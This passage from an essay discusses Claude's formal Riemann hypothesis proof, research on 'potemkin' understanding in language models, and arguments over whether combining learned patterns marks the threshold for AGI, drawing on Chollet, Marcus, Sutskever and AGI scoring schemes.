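Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how they replaced defined terms with their full definitions until the argument became one long chain, simplified it across the old divisions between files, and then repackaged it. In some places they found entirely new arguments. Volunteers who had tried only to delete unused code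 could remove just 8% or so, so most of the excess was in roundabout reasoning that the proof did use.

This is better evidence about the system than the first proof was. According to the project's own documentation, Claude wrote all of the code, and people gave directions and advice. Replacing one part of an argument without breaking the rest requires some understanding of what that part is for, although the checker would have caught any failed attempts.

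The number of lines is a poor measure of how easily people can follow a proof. Sernau's group also published a version written to be readable, and it is about four times as long as the compact one. Wilkenfeld's account suggests measuring instead how little a mathematician would have to remember to rebuild the argument. An expert can reconstruct much of Stepanov's proof from the idea of a polynomial with repeated zeros. Nobody seems able to do this yet for the new proof, since Rubinstein's guide has to leave 13 claims unproved.

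### Explaining and applying

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Teachers rely on the connection between these abilities, because a student who can explain a concept well can usually apply it.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the connection holds for language models. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first had to define a concept, then decide whether something was an example of it, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being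 one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed the three tasks 55%, 40% and 40% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it could tell that the word was wrong. It is hard to imagine a person doing all three. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern a potemkin.

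The 55% is twice the actual error rate, scaled so that pure guessing would score 100%. The models were therefore wrong on about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether something is an example of a concept. Some failures may also have a cause other than a missing concept. Language models process text as tokens rather than sounds, so a model could have the concept of an ABAB scheme and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme. People, including physics students, also misapply concepts they can define, so a comparison would need people's results on the same tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results may not hold for those of 2026.

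Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of understanding, so if Claude wrote a clear account of the theta lifts, that alone would not show that it understood them. The Riemann proof has the opposite problem to a potemkin, because the system used the ideas successfully before anyone could explain them properly.

### What solved problems are for

Many mathematicians care more about whether they understand a result themselves than about whether the system does. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes an interview that Terence Tao gave in March, eight months before Alpöge's release. Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect the solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Nearly everyone already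 believed the hypothesis, so learning that it is true changes little compared with learning why.

When the Riemann proof came out, Tao compared it with two other AI-assisted results announced the same day. Torres reports that Tao ranked the three by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the unease about the proof came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was.

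A defender of the performance view can accept all of this and reply that a proof too long for people, who have limited time and memory, could still be clear to a system that can hold more of it at once. People's failure to understand the proof wouldn't show that the system fails to understand it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't answer Tao, whose point is about what people gain.

People can also use the theorem without understanding its proof. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers runs a simple calculation with a series of trial values. If the broader version of the hypothesis is true, the test only needs to try values up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about 106,000 for a number near $10^{100}$. A programmer can now rely on that limit without following the proof. Many other theorems that depended on the hypothesis have become usable in the same way.

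The proof's methods are harder for people to reuse. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Programs have checked the proof's correctness, but mathematicians can use it as a dictionary only if they understand it. Slijepčević mentions several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis that each lack one or two pieces. He hopes to find a missing piece in Claude's argument and use it to complete one of them, which would give mathematicians a proof they could teach.

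## Is combining patterns the threshold of general intelligence?

Some sceptics treat composition as the line that AI systems would have to cross to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means being as capable as a person at nearly every kind of mental work. Their argument goes like this:

1. The world keeps presenting new combinations of circumstances.
2. No store of learned patterns can cover them all.
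3. A generally competent system must therefore be able to compose what it has learned.
4. Current systems can't do this.
5. So they won't become generally intelligent without a change of method.

In 2024, François Chollet told Patel in an interview that nobody can train a system on everything it will need, because the world keeps changing. Around the same time, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that language models are big curves fitted to data points. In his view, they could fill in the gaps between the points but couldn't invent anything, and developers had to correct their mistakes one query at a time.

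### Where the argument is weak

Many of the new combinations that the world presents can be handled in the same way as old ones. Almost every letter a postal worker sorts has a new combination of name, street and town, but the same procedure works for all of them. Chollet accepted that memorised skills could automate many jobs, potentially most of today's, as long as the work stayed the same.

Stored patterns can also cover more than the argument suggests. Suppose a pharmacist stocks 1,000 drugs. There are more than eight trillion possible combinations of five drugs, so no list could include every case. But if drugs interact only in pairs, a table of 499,500 pairs is enough, because the pharmacist can look up the ten pairs among a patient's five drugs and collect the warnings. This is a very simple kind of composition. A network can also learn patterns in how things combine, as Lake and Baroni's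 did through training on thousands of made-up languages.

General competence almost certainly needs composition, but a spreadsheet program can work out any new formula made of familiar operations, and nobody thinks it is close to general intelligence. The program doesn't learn its operations from data or decide which formulas are worth calculating. A system could therefore combine parts perfectly on demand and still lack the other two abilities, extracting an unstated concept and noticing what is worth combining.

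The claim that current systems can't combine patterns is the weakest part of the argument. Models have learned to combine invented functions, and OpenAI's model applied number theory to a geometry problem in a way that mathematicians had not found. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that models often fail to combine stored facts without writing out the steps, and that there is little evidence they notice useful connections without being asked.

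Even a real gap wouldn't show that developers need a new method. Redhardt and colleagues' networks improved as they grew and got more data, but larger networks did little better on Chang and colleagues' random tables. It is also unclear what counts as a new method. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as happened with chain of thought. A sceptic can call each such addition the change that was needed. Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), instead counts pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses as four drivers of one continuing trend.

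### Who has changed their mind?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman gave an influential list of what machines still lacked. They wanted machines to build models of the world from reusable parts, represent causes, and use earlier learning to learn faster. They also proposed giving machines some basic knowledge of physics and other minds from the start, as infants seem to have.

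One of their examples is Frostbite, a video game where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A network trained for 924 hours of play to compete with a person who had practised for about two hours. A person who has learned the game can also pursue a new goal straight away, such as getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over.

Composition can lead to false conclusions without the second ingredient, causality. A falling barometer predicts rain, and pushing the needle down makes the barometer fall. A system that combined these two reliable patterns without knowing what causes what might conclude that pushing the needle down brings rain.

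Lake's later work with Baroni showed that a standard network could learn to compose systematically with suitable training. This weakens the case for building composition into the design, but it doesn't reduce the need for causal models.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) still argues, as he long has, that AI needs explicit symbols and world models. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra wrote symbolic descriptions of the games it played. But he complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, which makes it hard to say whom its success vindicates. Marcus was right about the method if OpenAI built in special machinery for symbols. If Astra instead learned the notation in ordinary training, he was right that symbols help, but wrong if he thought larger pattern learners couldn't develop them.

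Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismisses the whole concept of AGI, according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* (2026). *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his alternative, a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions in an abstract form and uses those predictions to plan.

Chollet has moved further. Shortly after releasing ARC-AGI-3, he said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026). Scores then rose rapidly. In September, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he thought progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and that he had brought forward his forecast for AGI. The earlier date doesn't necessarily mean that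 he has given up his argument. He has long favoured combining neural networks with a search for short programs, and he could think that developers are now doing something similar.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, took an intermediate position in November 2025. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He later added that progress wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing.

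Sutskever compared two students to explain how a model can excel at tests and disappoint at work. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. Developers may choose training tasks with the tests in mind, in which case a high score shows how much a model has practised. He said this nine months before Astra's results, which are harder to explain by practice alone because the private games were new to the model.

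Other researchers expect current methods to go much further. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects systems to be better than people at almost everything not much later than 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki predicting "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Both men work for companies that benefit from such expectations, but Todd found that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other forecasters, including himself, had been too cautious.

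*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026. In November 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time* reported that Patel, the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group) and the safety researcher Paul Christiano had moved towards earlier dates. It also warned that some people were now overreacting.

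### One ability among several, or the core?

Whether composition is the threshold also depends on what people mean by general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Composition is close to the core of this definition, because building a new skill from old ones is much faster than learning it from scratch. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. It also describes ARC-AGI-2 as his test of compositional generalisation. Claude Opus 5 now scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

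Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the co-authors. They adapt a standard theory of human abilities and give up to ten points for each of ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
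| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Composition is not scored separately. It falls mostly under on-the-spot reasoning, which includes finding rules, drawing conclusions and planning. A perfect score in that category would raise GPT-5's total by only three points, to 60. If composition were a threshold for general intelligence, crossing it should raise the total by more than that.

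But the small difference is partly due to the way the points are added. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds this idea into the score:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

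Here $s_i$ is the share of the available points that the system earns for ability $i$. With $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and a smaller $p$ makes it harder for strengths to compensate for weaknesses. On the scores in the table, GPT-5 gets 57% with $p=1$, 49% with $p=0.5$, and zero as $p$ approaches zero. If it earned a single point for storing memories, the ordinary average would rise to 58%, but the score as $p$ approaches zero would rise from zero to 49%. The same small improvement can therefore look like gradual progress or like crossing a threshold, depending on the choice of $p$.

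Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by comparing them with people. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Learning new skills is one of those tasks, but combining patterns has no special status because the levels are designed to measure results, regardless of how a system gets them. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes points out that Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether it meets that standard.

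These definitions also differ on whether a system has to act without being asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions based on human ability tests don't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could qualify as an AGI without noticing any connection it wasn't asked about.

### Other candidates for the missing ingredient

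Sutskever's complaint about generalisation covers more than composition. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring every attempt. Evolution may explain part of this, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But they didn't need mathematics or programming, and people also learn those from relatively few examples. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. Models may be catching up in at least some settings, since Astra used fewer moves than people in unfamiliar games. However, its earlier training used far more data than a person ever sees.

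Another candidate for the threshold is the ability to learn on the job. Sutskever argues that people are not AGIs in the usual sense, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any profession, rather than one who is already an expert in all of them. Current models mostly keep new information in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a workaround that becomes inefficient and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

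But learning on the job would not remove the need for composition. Balesni and colleagues' models could learn invented facts by changing their weights but couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps. An employee who remembered every new rule but couldn't apply two at once would still struggle with the work.

Reliability is the third candidate. In 2023, Sutskever named it as possibly the hardest challenge, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. In 2025, he described a model that fixes one programming error but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. Marcus now says the key question about Astra's world models is how robust they are. As with the Tower of Hanoi, it can be hard to tell from a failure whether a system can't combine rules or only does so unreliably.

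These candidates overlap too much for any one of them to be the missing ingredient. A system that combined patterns perfectly but had no lasting memory would have to keep relearning its job. Perfect memory wouldn't be enough either, because a system that couldn't combine what it had learned would need a separate lesson for every case.

### Can a gradual ability have a threshold?

AI systems' abilities so far look more uneven than a single threshold would suggest. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), wondered how a model that could make progress on Erdős problems could score only 7.8% on games that most people find fairly easy. People's abilities are uneven too, but a person who could make progress on Erdős problems would not usually do so badly at such games.

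The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is weaker evidence of a threshold than it seems, because the test squares the efficiency of each solution, which exaggerates the change. OpenAI's models went from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with Astra in about five months. A model that finished every level in 3.6 times as many moves as a person would score about 7.8%. Cutting that to 1.26 times as many would raise its score to about 63%. This is only an illustration, since actual models also leave some levels unfinished.

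ARC Prize's results are better evidence for a threshold. They show a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved. There may therefore be a threshold within each game, and the average may rise gradually because models cross it in some games before others.

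There is also a mathematical reason why gradual improvement could have sudden effects. In 1960, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied what happens when links join randomly chosen pairs of points. If the points are a million facts, and each link is a pair that a system can combine, then with 250,000 links the largest connected group contains only a few dozen facts. With a million links, it contains about 800,000. A large group starts to form at around 500,000 links, when each fact has one link on average. A system that slowly got better at combining pairs could therefore go quite suddenly from many small, separate groups of facts to one large network.

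Real knowledge isn't linked at random. A connected network also helps only if the system can follow its links. With a million links, two facts in the large group are typically 20 or more links apart. Small errors at each link would often break a path that long, as they do in a long chain of thought. If there is such a threshold, it depends as much on how reliably a system follows links as on whether it can combine patterns.

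Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a looser idea in mind when he said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked most features of today's phones. People may well eventually agree on such a date, but no test could confirm it now.

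A threshold is easier to test if its defenders say in advance what would count as crossing it. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI had arrived, so it isn't changing its standard by declining to call Astra an AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks for AI. On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, which Astra may be close to doing.
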